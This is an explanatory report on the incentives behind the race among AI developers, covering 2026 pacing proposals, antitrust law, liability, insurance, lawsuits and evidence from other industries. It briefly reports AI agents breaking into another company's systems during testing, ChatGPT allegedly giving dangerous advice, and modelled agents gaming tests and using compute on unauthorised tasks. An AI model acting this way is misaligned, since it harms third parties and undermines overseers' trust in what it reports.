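### The calls to slow down in 2026

In the model, pacing becomes easier if rivals can see each other's progress sooner, if a firm gains less from speed, or if the penalty for breaking away is larger. The 2026 proposals differ in which of these they would change.

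In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. By September, 1,386 people had signed. The statement asked for help developing the tools that pacing would need, and tools for checking on rivals would improve observability. It didn't change what any company earned by racing. But if the hazard is in the middle range, even a statement can help, because each firm's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

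In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September and argued for slowing down, both because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the break-in by OpenAI's agents suggested that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. In the model, a greater hazard makes pacing more attractive, but faster development can make it less attractive. If full speed rose by a quarter while safety work went no faster, the hazard needed for pacing to beat racing would rise from 0.1 to 0.15.

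Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators access like that of its own employees.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. This step mainly makes companies easier to observe, and Amodei calls it the key to verifying any promise to slow down. How much it helps depends on what the evaluators are allowed to tell others. If they report only on safety practices, rivals still won't know how far ahead a company's unreleased models are. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who warned that the arrangement would remain "company-controlled" until the companies' commitments were firm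 and public.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the call the day it was made. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That may slightly reduce what the company gains from speed, since it no longer has to impress investors before a listing.

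China is the main difficulty for the second step. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, which DeepSeek estimated in April at three to six months. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research first, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume if negotiations failed. This is the same gamble the leader takes in the example, since it succeeds only if the rival also slows down once it has caught up.

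### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The first three would mostly improve observability. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Finishing first would then do less to keep a developer ahead. Because the limit would be a law, a developer that broke it could face a state penalty as well as a response from its rivals.

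Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, "as an experiment", and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, Häggström's illustrative number, the waits would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law. The longer total is closer to the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because developers could keep using their older models for research.

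A short wait does limit what Anthropic loses if nobody follows. It is also weak evidence that the company would accept a long one.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Many critics suspect the companies want rules that would protect them from competition. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their call was otherwise a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are meant to control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he made his proposal. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic after the November outline.

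In the middle range of the model, a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would ask for a common rule, because slowing down alone might only make it lose its lead. A company that wanted protection would ask for the same rule, so the request doesn't show which motive a company has.

Whether a slowdown rule protects the leading companies depends on its design. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead by letting its rival catch up. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. A law with the same scope would slow the leader and leave followers free to catch up. A rule that froze everyone's position, or required audits that only large companies could afford, would protect the leaders. Such a rule might still reduce the danger, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a race with fewer firms can be safer.

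Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies from one country setting limits for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". The model gives some support to this worry, because firms that are free to coordinate won't necessarily choose the safest arrangement. Under certain conditions, which the example meets, two cooperating firms can both earn more by taking turns developing above the safety threshold than by pacing.

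### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering whether the agreements had any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

An agreement to delay AI models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers four ways developers might pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

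| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, with no agreement | Low |
| Developers sign a contract to pause | High, because a court may condemn it without weighing its benefits |
| Developers each promise a shared auditor to pause if anyone's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help their defence |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

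In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it if that rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead argues that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but that assisting the rival would probably require an agreement, which could break the law.

Pacing as in Fudenberg and Koh's model needs no agreement, because each firm watches the other and responds. US courts have refused to treat such parallel behaviour as illegal in itself. But firms that are already racing must come to expect restraint from each other, and the obvious way to build that expectation is to talk. Sharing details of unreleased models can also raise antitrust concerns, so the law may make it harder for firms to observe each other as well as to reach agreements.

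Altman said that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption before working on safety, while Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Both can be right, since a company can invite evaluators in without consulting its rivals but takes a legal risk if it agrees with those rivals on how fast to move. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. An administration's promise not to sue wouldn't remove the risk, because states, businesses and individuals can also bring antitrust cases.

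*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A legal speed limit would remove the need for one, because companies that slow down to obey a law don't violate antitrust rules.

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that President Trump first responded to the September call with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" By the end of the month, however, his administration had reached the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading companies. Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

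*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

These audits could make it easier for rivals to observe each other, provided that the auditors examine unreleased models and rivals learn something from the results. The accord doesn't change what a company gains by moving faster. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that breaks it mainly risks harm to its reputation and a response from its rivals.

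Congress is considering stronger measures. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. A developer that sped up at the expense of safety work could then lose the revenue it was seeking, even if its rivals never noticed.

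## When customers, courts and insurers make safety pay

If testing is profitable, a developer will do it without a law or an agreement with its rivals. Customers may pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. A profitable company can also afford more testers, and it has more to lose from a disaster. Whether these incentives are strong enough depends on who suffers when a model goes wrong and how much of the damage the developer pays for.

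### Selling a safer model to other businesses

Many people use AI models through another company's product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a single provider that sells model access to several competing companies. In its example, these companies are travel agencies that want a chatbot to answer travellers' questions. The chatbot saves an agency money but damages its reputation if it gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

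The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, for example with its own data.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

In the main version of the model, the provider pays nothing when an accident happens. It gains from safety only because agencies will pay a higher fee for an AI model that causes fewer accidents.

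An agency's cost per sale is

a + b / S^β,

where S is the amount of useful safety training behind its chatbot, including the provider's. The cost with perfect training is a, while b measures how expensive accidents are and β how quickly extra training reduces them.

Safer chatbots lower a travel agency's costs, so it can sell more trips, including some to its rivals' customers. In this case, such business stealing increases spending on safety. The agencies as a group would prefer to spend less, because the sales they take from each other cancel out.

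The table applies Tsoy's formulas to an invented case in which β is 1, the agencies offer similar but not identical services, and they add some training of their own. The level that two competing agencies choose is set at 100.

| Competing agencies | Safety level each chooses | Level that maximises the industry's profit | Level that maximises profit plus consumers' gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 107 |
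| 5 | 80 | 42 | 73 |
| 10 | 62 | 24 | 53 |

In every row, the agencies choose more safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But each agency chooses less as the number of competitors grows, because it sells fewer trips and so gains less from a lower cost per trip. The last column leaves out the harm that accidents do to travellers. Counting it would raise the best level if training could prevent most of that harm.

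The provider may still spend too little, because it pays the whole cost of its safety work and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose it can negotiate a flat subscription worth half of what its work saves the agencies, and that four times as much training data is only twice as useful to them. The provider then buys a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain if they all paid for more, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has made its choice.

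In this example, the agencies make up the difference, so the finished chatbots are just as safe but cost more to produce. If the agencies did no safety work, the provider's spending would determine how safe the chatbots were.

Tsoy's model covers frequent, limited errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training, and it explicitly excludes catastrophes. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that makes fewer embarrassing mistakes, but little reason to pay for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon.

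### How a weak rule can make products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that safety can fall when regulators set a minimum standard for the companies that adapt AI models. In their basic model, a provider and one business customer agree on how to divide the revenue from a product. The provider then does some safety work, and the customer adds more. Safer products bring in more revenue.

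Suppose revenue equals the product's safety level, the two companies split that revenue equally, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the improvement it makes. Without regulation, each company raises safety by 0.25, so the product's safety level reaches 0.50.

| Minimum standard | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
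| Customer must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Customer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.50 and customer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a standard, the customer would add only 0.25 even if the provider did nothing. With a standard of 0.49, the customer has to make up whatever the provider leaves undone, and the customer still makes a small profit. The provider therefore stops spending on safety and collects its half of the revenue. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, while a lower one has no effect.

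Standards for both companies can double the level of safety and make both richer. The companies wouldn't reach this outcome by themselves, because each would gain by cutting its own spending on safety. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

A weak standard doesn't backfire in Tsoy's model, because the agencies already make up for any safety work the provider leaves undone. A standard below their chosen level therefore gives the provider no new way to shift costs onto them. The provider also negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so a less safe AI model earns it less, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model the companies agree beforehand how to share the revenue. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost function and not modeling competition and bargaining directly.

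Regulating business customers and leaving the model's provider alone is risky if those customers wouldn't fix an unsafe model without being forced to.

### Harm that buyers see, miss or never suffer

Customers quickly notice some faults, such as wrong answers and broken code, and can switch to another model. Other dangers are hard for customers to see before they buy. For example, a company can't easily tell whether an AI agent will delete its records once in every 100,000 tasks.

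*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025), a review of research on accidents and insurance, reports that the less buyers can tell about a product's safety, the further that safety tends to fall below the best level for society. A good reputation can partly replace direct information, but its effect weakens as competition grows. Buyers also have to wait for something to go wrong before they can learn from it, though independent certificates and warranties can help them sooner.

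Some of the worst harm would fall on people who aren't customers, such as the patients of a hacked hospital, and they can't punish the developer by switching to a rival.

Suppose a round of tests costs $20 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. If the harm would fall on customers and they can all tell that the model is safer, the developer could earn up to $100 million more from them. If the only customers who can tell are those who would suffer a tenth of the harm, it could earn at most $10 million more, and the tests would lose money. If the harm would fall on outsiders, the developer earns nothing extra from sales, so the tests would pay for themselves only if it expected to be liable for at least a fifth of the damage.

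A model can harm outsiders even before it goes on sale. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) complained to Altman about this in August. Nobody had bought the experimental model involved, so customers had no chance to reject it.

Even companies that suffer directly from badly behaved AI may do too little about it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies whose AI agents may spend computing capacity on unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Market prices partly restrain the agents. When the agents do less useful work, companies want fewer workers, wages fall and useful AI work becomes more profitable. An agent that partly values profit then has a reason to return to that work.

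But the agents' misbehaviour also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, and each company treats that risk as outside its control. In Pinter's model, checking the agents more thoroughly doesn't always help, because wages rise again and weaken the restraint. People can be better off if all companies move a little money from AI capacity to checking, but no company has enough reason to do this alone.

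### What a developer can pay

Liability can give a developer a reason to protect people who aren't its customers. Shifting accident costs that customers already bear matters less. In Tsoy's model, if a regulator moved part of the agencies' accident costs to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to match and safety would stay the same. Adding new liability would increase safety if training could prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise it might reduce safety, because lower profits would give the companies less reason to invest.

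The main limit on liability for a catastrophe is what the developer can afford. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, its owners can lose at most a tenth of the damage. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay what a court would order, a problem that the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. Under Choi and colleagues' formula for the right liability, D / (1 + C), the company would owe $500 billion if consumers gained as much as the firm.

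Suppose the chance of this disaster is 1%, and six months of tests would halve it. The tests would save society $5 billion on average but save the owners only $500 million. If each month of delay cost the owners $100 million, they would lose money by testing, because the delay would cost them $600 million.

The limit also weakens the incentive to make a disaster smaller. Reducing the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion would greatly help the victims, but the owners would lose the whole company either way.

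Trout describes two effects that can make a company more careful than this suggests. First, if the company goes bankrupt, its owners would have lost the money spent on testing anyway. This lowers the expected cost of testing to them, but a 1% chance of bankruptcy lowers it by only about 1%. Second, owners want the company to survive, which may matter more because bankruptcy would cost them future profits as well as present assets. A company may even take too much care if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, but it tends to take too little if it is more likely to run out of money.

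In this respect, profit helps to pay for safety, and growth can too. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that OpenAI's valuation rose from about $17 billion when ChatGPT launched to more than $850 billion in 2026. Its owners now have far more to lose than a start-up's owners. However, victims might collect much less than that. Trout points out that AI start-ups' most valuable assets are often ideas, brands and skilled staff, which lose value or leave when a company fails.

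Victims must also prove who caused the harm. Trout thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for some harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because it would be hard to show which system was responsible. A developer has even less to fear from liability if it expects the government to rescue it or compensate the victims.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts have begun to consider how much AI companies owe the people their products harm. Kentucky's case against Character Technologies was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In the press release *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general accuses the company and its chief executive,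 Sam Altman, of putting speed to market and commercial gain ahead of users' safety.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated their separate suits and used the same outside lawyers. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. They also blame OpenAI for AI agents that hacked into other companies.

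Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states suing OpenAI accuse it of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Customers can't check this, so a court ruling could give developers a reason to do the testing they advertise, though it could also lead them to advertise their testing less.

The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that these are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI says it already has age-specific protections, including parental controls, and will keep working with experts to strengthen them.

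OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Many concern harm to users. In one case, described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive.

It is less clear that lawsuits give developers a reason to protect people who don't use their products. PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* mentions a suit alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. If such a suit succeeded, developers would have a stronger reason to prevent harm to non-users. The state suits rely on consumer protection laws, which may be less useful to a company that an AI agent has hacked.

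Legal settlements can be large enough that avoiding them could justify a lot of safety testing. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to children on its social media platforms. A settlement of that size would cost OpenAI about 2% of its $850 billion valuation. If delaying a release by a month for testing cost $100 million, the delay would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a settlement by 0.6 percentage points.

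Lawsuits can also hurt a company before a court reaches a verdict. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Florida sued it, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* noted that the company would have to disclose the suit to investors.

The claims in these cases are still allegations, and most concern harm that individual users have already suffered. The cases give developers a reason to test how a chatbot talks to a suicidal teenager, but they provide much less evidence about whether a developer would pay for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

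### When insurance would lead to more testing

Insurance can make a developer less careful because someone else pays for accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by auditing developers, making them pay part of each claim, charging less to those that test well, or refusing coverage.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, and more testing would halve that chance. For simplicity, suppose also that the insurer covers all the damage and charges exactly the loss it expects. The table shows how much the testing would save the developer each year.

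| Insurance | Developer worth $5bn | Developer worth $100bn |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25m | $100m |
| Full cover, with a lower premium for good testing | $100m | $100m |
| Full cover, with the same premium for everyone | $0 | $0 |

If the testing costs $60 million, the smaller developer will do it only if it has insurance and the insurer rewards good testing. Without insurance, it can't lose more than $5 billion, so it ignores most of the damage. For the same reason, it has little incentive to buy full cover, so a law would probably have to require it. The larger developer would do the testing without insurance. If the insurer can't tell good testing from bad, insurance removes both developers' reason to test.

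An insurer may still help a large developer that is too optimistic. If the developer puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% but its insurer puts it at 1%, the developer has to pay a premium based on the higher figure. Trout considers overconfidence common in young industries with many start-ups and thinks insurers are better at judging rare disasters.

Insurance does less to address the race between developers. If the premium matches the risk, a developer that could pay for the damage itself faces the same choice between safety and speed as it would without insurance. Trout argues that insurers would have to do more than set prices, for example by paying for safety research or requiring the developers they insure to follow a safety code. An insurer that covers several rivals doesn't care which of them wins, so it has no reason to sacrifice safety for a lead.

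Existing insurance policies offer little cover for catastrophes. They almost certainly exclude acts resembling war, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit how much the insurer pays for a single mistake. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks more broadly.

Trout therefore proposes a law that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably with a single specialised insurer they jointly own. A subsidiary that insured only its parent company wouldn't meet the requirement. Trout prefers this to a broad requirement that also covers routine accidents, because customers and ordinary liability already do more to prevent those.

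Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. Critics of using insurance to promote safety point out that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business, or helped customers avoid liability by complying only on paper and hiding information. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but it would still have to estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened.

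The amount of cover is also limited. Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies can buy no more than about $20 billion. If a developer worth $100 billion had that much cover and caused $1 trillion of damage, its owners and insurers would together lose at most $120 billion, and other people would bear the remaining 88% of the damage.

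## Evidence from other industries and from experiments

The models so far show when a firm would gain by cutting its testing, but not whether real organisations do so. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in fields with better records than AI, including science, drug approval and car inspection. In most of the studies below, people took less care when they hurried or competed, but competition made software companies more careful.

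### What haste does to quality

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores in *Race to the Bottom* to test whether scientists do worse work when they expect competition.

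Their sample was 20,434 newly solved structures. They couldn't observe how much competition a team expected, so they estimated how much attention each protein would attract by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result. The predictions used only facts known in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Teams working on a promising protein (90th percentile) had about a 10% chance of racing another team, compared with 6% for an unpromising one (10th percentile). They also finished about two and a half months sooner, and their structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to take an average structure down to roughly the 24th percentile.

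Adjusting for protein size, a good guide to how hard a protein is to solve, reduced the quality gap between promising and unpromising proteins by only about a tenth, so difficulty seems to explain little of it. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to map as many proteins as possible, and which publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. These groups and ordinary laboratories did equally good work on unpromising proteins. Quality was lower on promising proteins in both, but the drop was 0.4 standard deviations larger in the ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute this difference to competition and consider it a cautious estimate.

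The direct comparison is less convincing, because teams that were actually in a race spent about five months less on the work but their structures were not measurably worse. Hill and Stein argue that fear of a rival matters more than having one, since a team may rush to beat a competitor who doesn't exist or take its time because it doesn't know about a real one. They tested this by surveying scientists in several fields about an imaginary project and randomly varying how competitive it seemed. Scientists who thought the project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

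Later teams made up most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the whole experiment at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, which is more than it would have cost for the first teams to slow down.

A deadline can cause haste even without a competitor. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has promised quick decisions. By 2008, its target was to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months. That year, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected results for 1993 to 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved just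 before a deadline, 15% later had a severe safety problem, meaning that they left the market or received the FDA's strongest warning, compared with 5% of the other 226 drugs.

These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors could change the result considerably. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Carpenter corrected them after the FDA pointed out mistakes. He admitted leaving out "four or five" warnings, but said the agency's records had gaps too.

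A follow-up study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), covered a longer period and a wider range of safety problems. It found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that these approvals led to more problems. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the rush cut short the last stage of the review, when the agency settles a drug's label and how to manage its risks. AI developers face a similar temptation to cut short retesting after a fix, because it also comes last.

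Difficult applications may take longest and so end up near the deadline even if nobody rushes. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing similar drugs, but matching can't remove differences that the records don't show. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, challenged their analysis; Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA. Even if the link is real, the benefit of getting drugs to patients sooner might outweigh the harm, as Carpenter and colleagues accept.

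### When customers want a lenient test

The people who took the drugs in the drug study wanted them to be safe, but sometimes customers prefer a less careful test. New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions, and drivers usually just want to pass. A garage that passes a car may keep the driver's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. The people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage the driver chooses.

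*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Each extra competitor had a smaller effect than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth. Garages with many competitors were also more likely to lose a customer after failing a car. Competition increased leniency more at new garages, which had few regular customers, than at established ones, and it had less effect at garages whose customers were unlikely to leave.

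Competition had a larger effect on pass rates for older cars, whose tests are easier to fake. Mechanics test these cars at the exhaust pipe and can cheat by putting a different car on the machine, while in newer cars an onboard computer records the faults. A high pass rate alone doesn't prove that a garage is cheating, since drivers in areas with many garages might own cleaner cars. But if that were the whole explanation, competition should not have mattered more for the tests that are easier to fake.

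Fixed prices may have made the problem worse, because garages that can't offer a cheaper test have fewer legal ways to attract customers. The effect might be weaker where businesses can set their own prices. But Bennett and colleagues mention a similar pattern in finance, where companies pay agencies to rate the bonds they issue. When a third agency began to compete, ratings rose and became less accurate.

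AI developers also choose and pay some of their own testers, including the external auditors that the White House wants them to hire. An auditor that wants to keep its clients has the same reason as a garage to be lenient, especially if developers can easily switch auditors. If auditors are lenient, spending more on audits would do little for safety. The garage study suggests that a regulator could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning auditors to developers, or by using tests whose results are hard to manipulate.

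### When rivalry or profit goes with more care

Competition can also improve quality. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets kept more goods in stock when they had more competitors. Customers notice an empty shelf immediately and can go elsewhere. However, research on other retailers and on factories found the reverse.

Arora, Forman, Nandkumar and Telang (2010), in *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, studied software security flaws that affected several companies' products. Companies released a fix sooner when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw. Once a flaw has been announced, customers can easily see which companies have fixed it, so being slow is embarrassing.

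The study measured the speed of repairs, not their quality or the amount of testing before release. A company that can patch quickly might even test less beforehand, because a mistake will do it less harm. Rivalry could therefore make AI developers quicker to block a jailbreak that is already public without making them search harder for jailbreaks before a launch.

In a 1990 study of large US airlines, Rose found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. This fits the idea that profit helps pay for safety, but it is only a correlation, and good management might explain both the profits and the safety record. Growth also differs from profit, because a company that spends everything it earns and borrows more to grow may have as little money for safety as a struggling airline.

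### An AI race for small stakes

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do when they can see a rival gaining on them, which none of the studies above shows. They paired volunteers online and asked each one to play a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and immediately paid a little more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

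The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, or half of it in a tie. But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was

maximum risk × share of the winner's choices that were unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The last three columns of the table give a player's expected earnings from a nine-round race, derived from the rules.

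| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after round one | Both players always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | £1.18 | £1.22 | £2.18 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | £1.18 | £0.54 | £2.06 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | £1.18 | £0.14 | £1.99 |

In the two riskier groups, both players would do much better if both stayed safe than if both raced. But a player who expects a safe rival can earn far more by making a single unsafe choice, because a half-step lead wins the whole prize. This may be why it mattered so little whether the risk was 60% or 90%.

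Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two predictions before collecting any data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected unsafe choices to depend on how much risk people accepted in a separate gambling task.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not playing as their original model predicted. This group chose unsafe development more often, but it also differed in other ways. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality, other personal characteristics and partners' influence on each other, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

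The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found in the 338 participants' choices was that people copied their rivals. In the most detailed analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. In the type of analysis they had registered in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

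The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker, despite the paper's title. In the most detailed analysis, players who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but only if both players had just chosen safe development. The result was barely significant, and it lost significance without each player's first choice. A simpler analysis showed no such effect. The rules also gave trailing players a reason to take risks, since only a winner could suffer a setback, whereas a company in second place would still have to pay for harm its model caused.

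The experiment isolates a mechanism that is hard to observe in companies. It suggests that ordinary people, with no special taste for risk, tend to respond to a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. But a player who copies a rival's unsafe choices will also return to safe development when the rival does, and this copying is what sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The experiment can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because Fernández Domingos and Han gave every participant a rival and had no comparison group that played alone. The game also leaves out externalities, since an unsafe choice didn't hurt anyone else. People might have been more careful if a mistake had harmed a stranger, or less careful if the stranger had borne the whole loss.

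Companies also differ from volunteers playing for a few pounds because they have lawyers, boards and reputations, and often more than two rivals. The players saw each other's choices after every round, whereas a developer may not know how thoroughly a rival has tested its model. It is therefore reasonable to expect some copying among AI developers, but the figures of 56% and 64% do not measure how often a company would cut its tests.

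### Which cases resemble AI

The cases differ in whether buyers can see a fault, whether someone has to approve the product, and whether anyone can fix the fault later.

| Case | Can buyers see the fault? | Must someone approve it first? | Can someone fix it later? | What the study found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Yes, from public scores | No | Yes, with a new experiment | Lower quality where scientists expected rivals |
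| New drugs | Rarely | Yes, the FDA | Partly, with a warning or withdrawal | More safety problems after approvals near a deadline |
| Car inspections | They may prefer a lenient test | Yes, the garage | Partly, by repairing the car | More passes where garages had more competitors |
| Software flaws | Yes, once they are public | No | Yes, with a patch | Faster fixes when rivals had the same flaw |
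| Airlines | Mostly after an accident | Yes, a regulator | No | More accidents at less profitable airlines |

Making quality visible isn't enough to protect it. Anyone can look up a protein structure's quality scores, but scientists still rushed because the credit went to whoever finished first. Publishing the safety test results of AI models would therefore help only if customers cared more about the results than about getting the newest model. An approval process isn't enough either if the people who run it are short of time or depend on the applicant for business.

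Some faults in AI models, such as broken code or a public jailbreak, resemble software flaws. Customers can see them, and the developer can fix them in a model that runs on its own computers, but not in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

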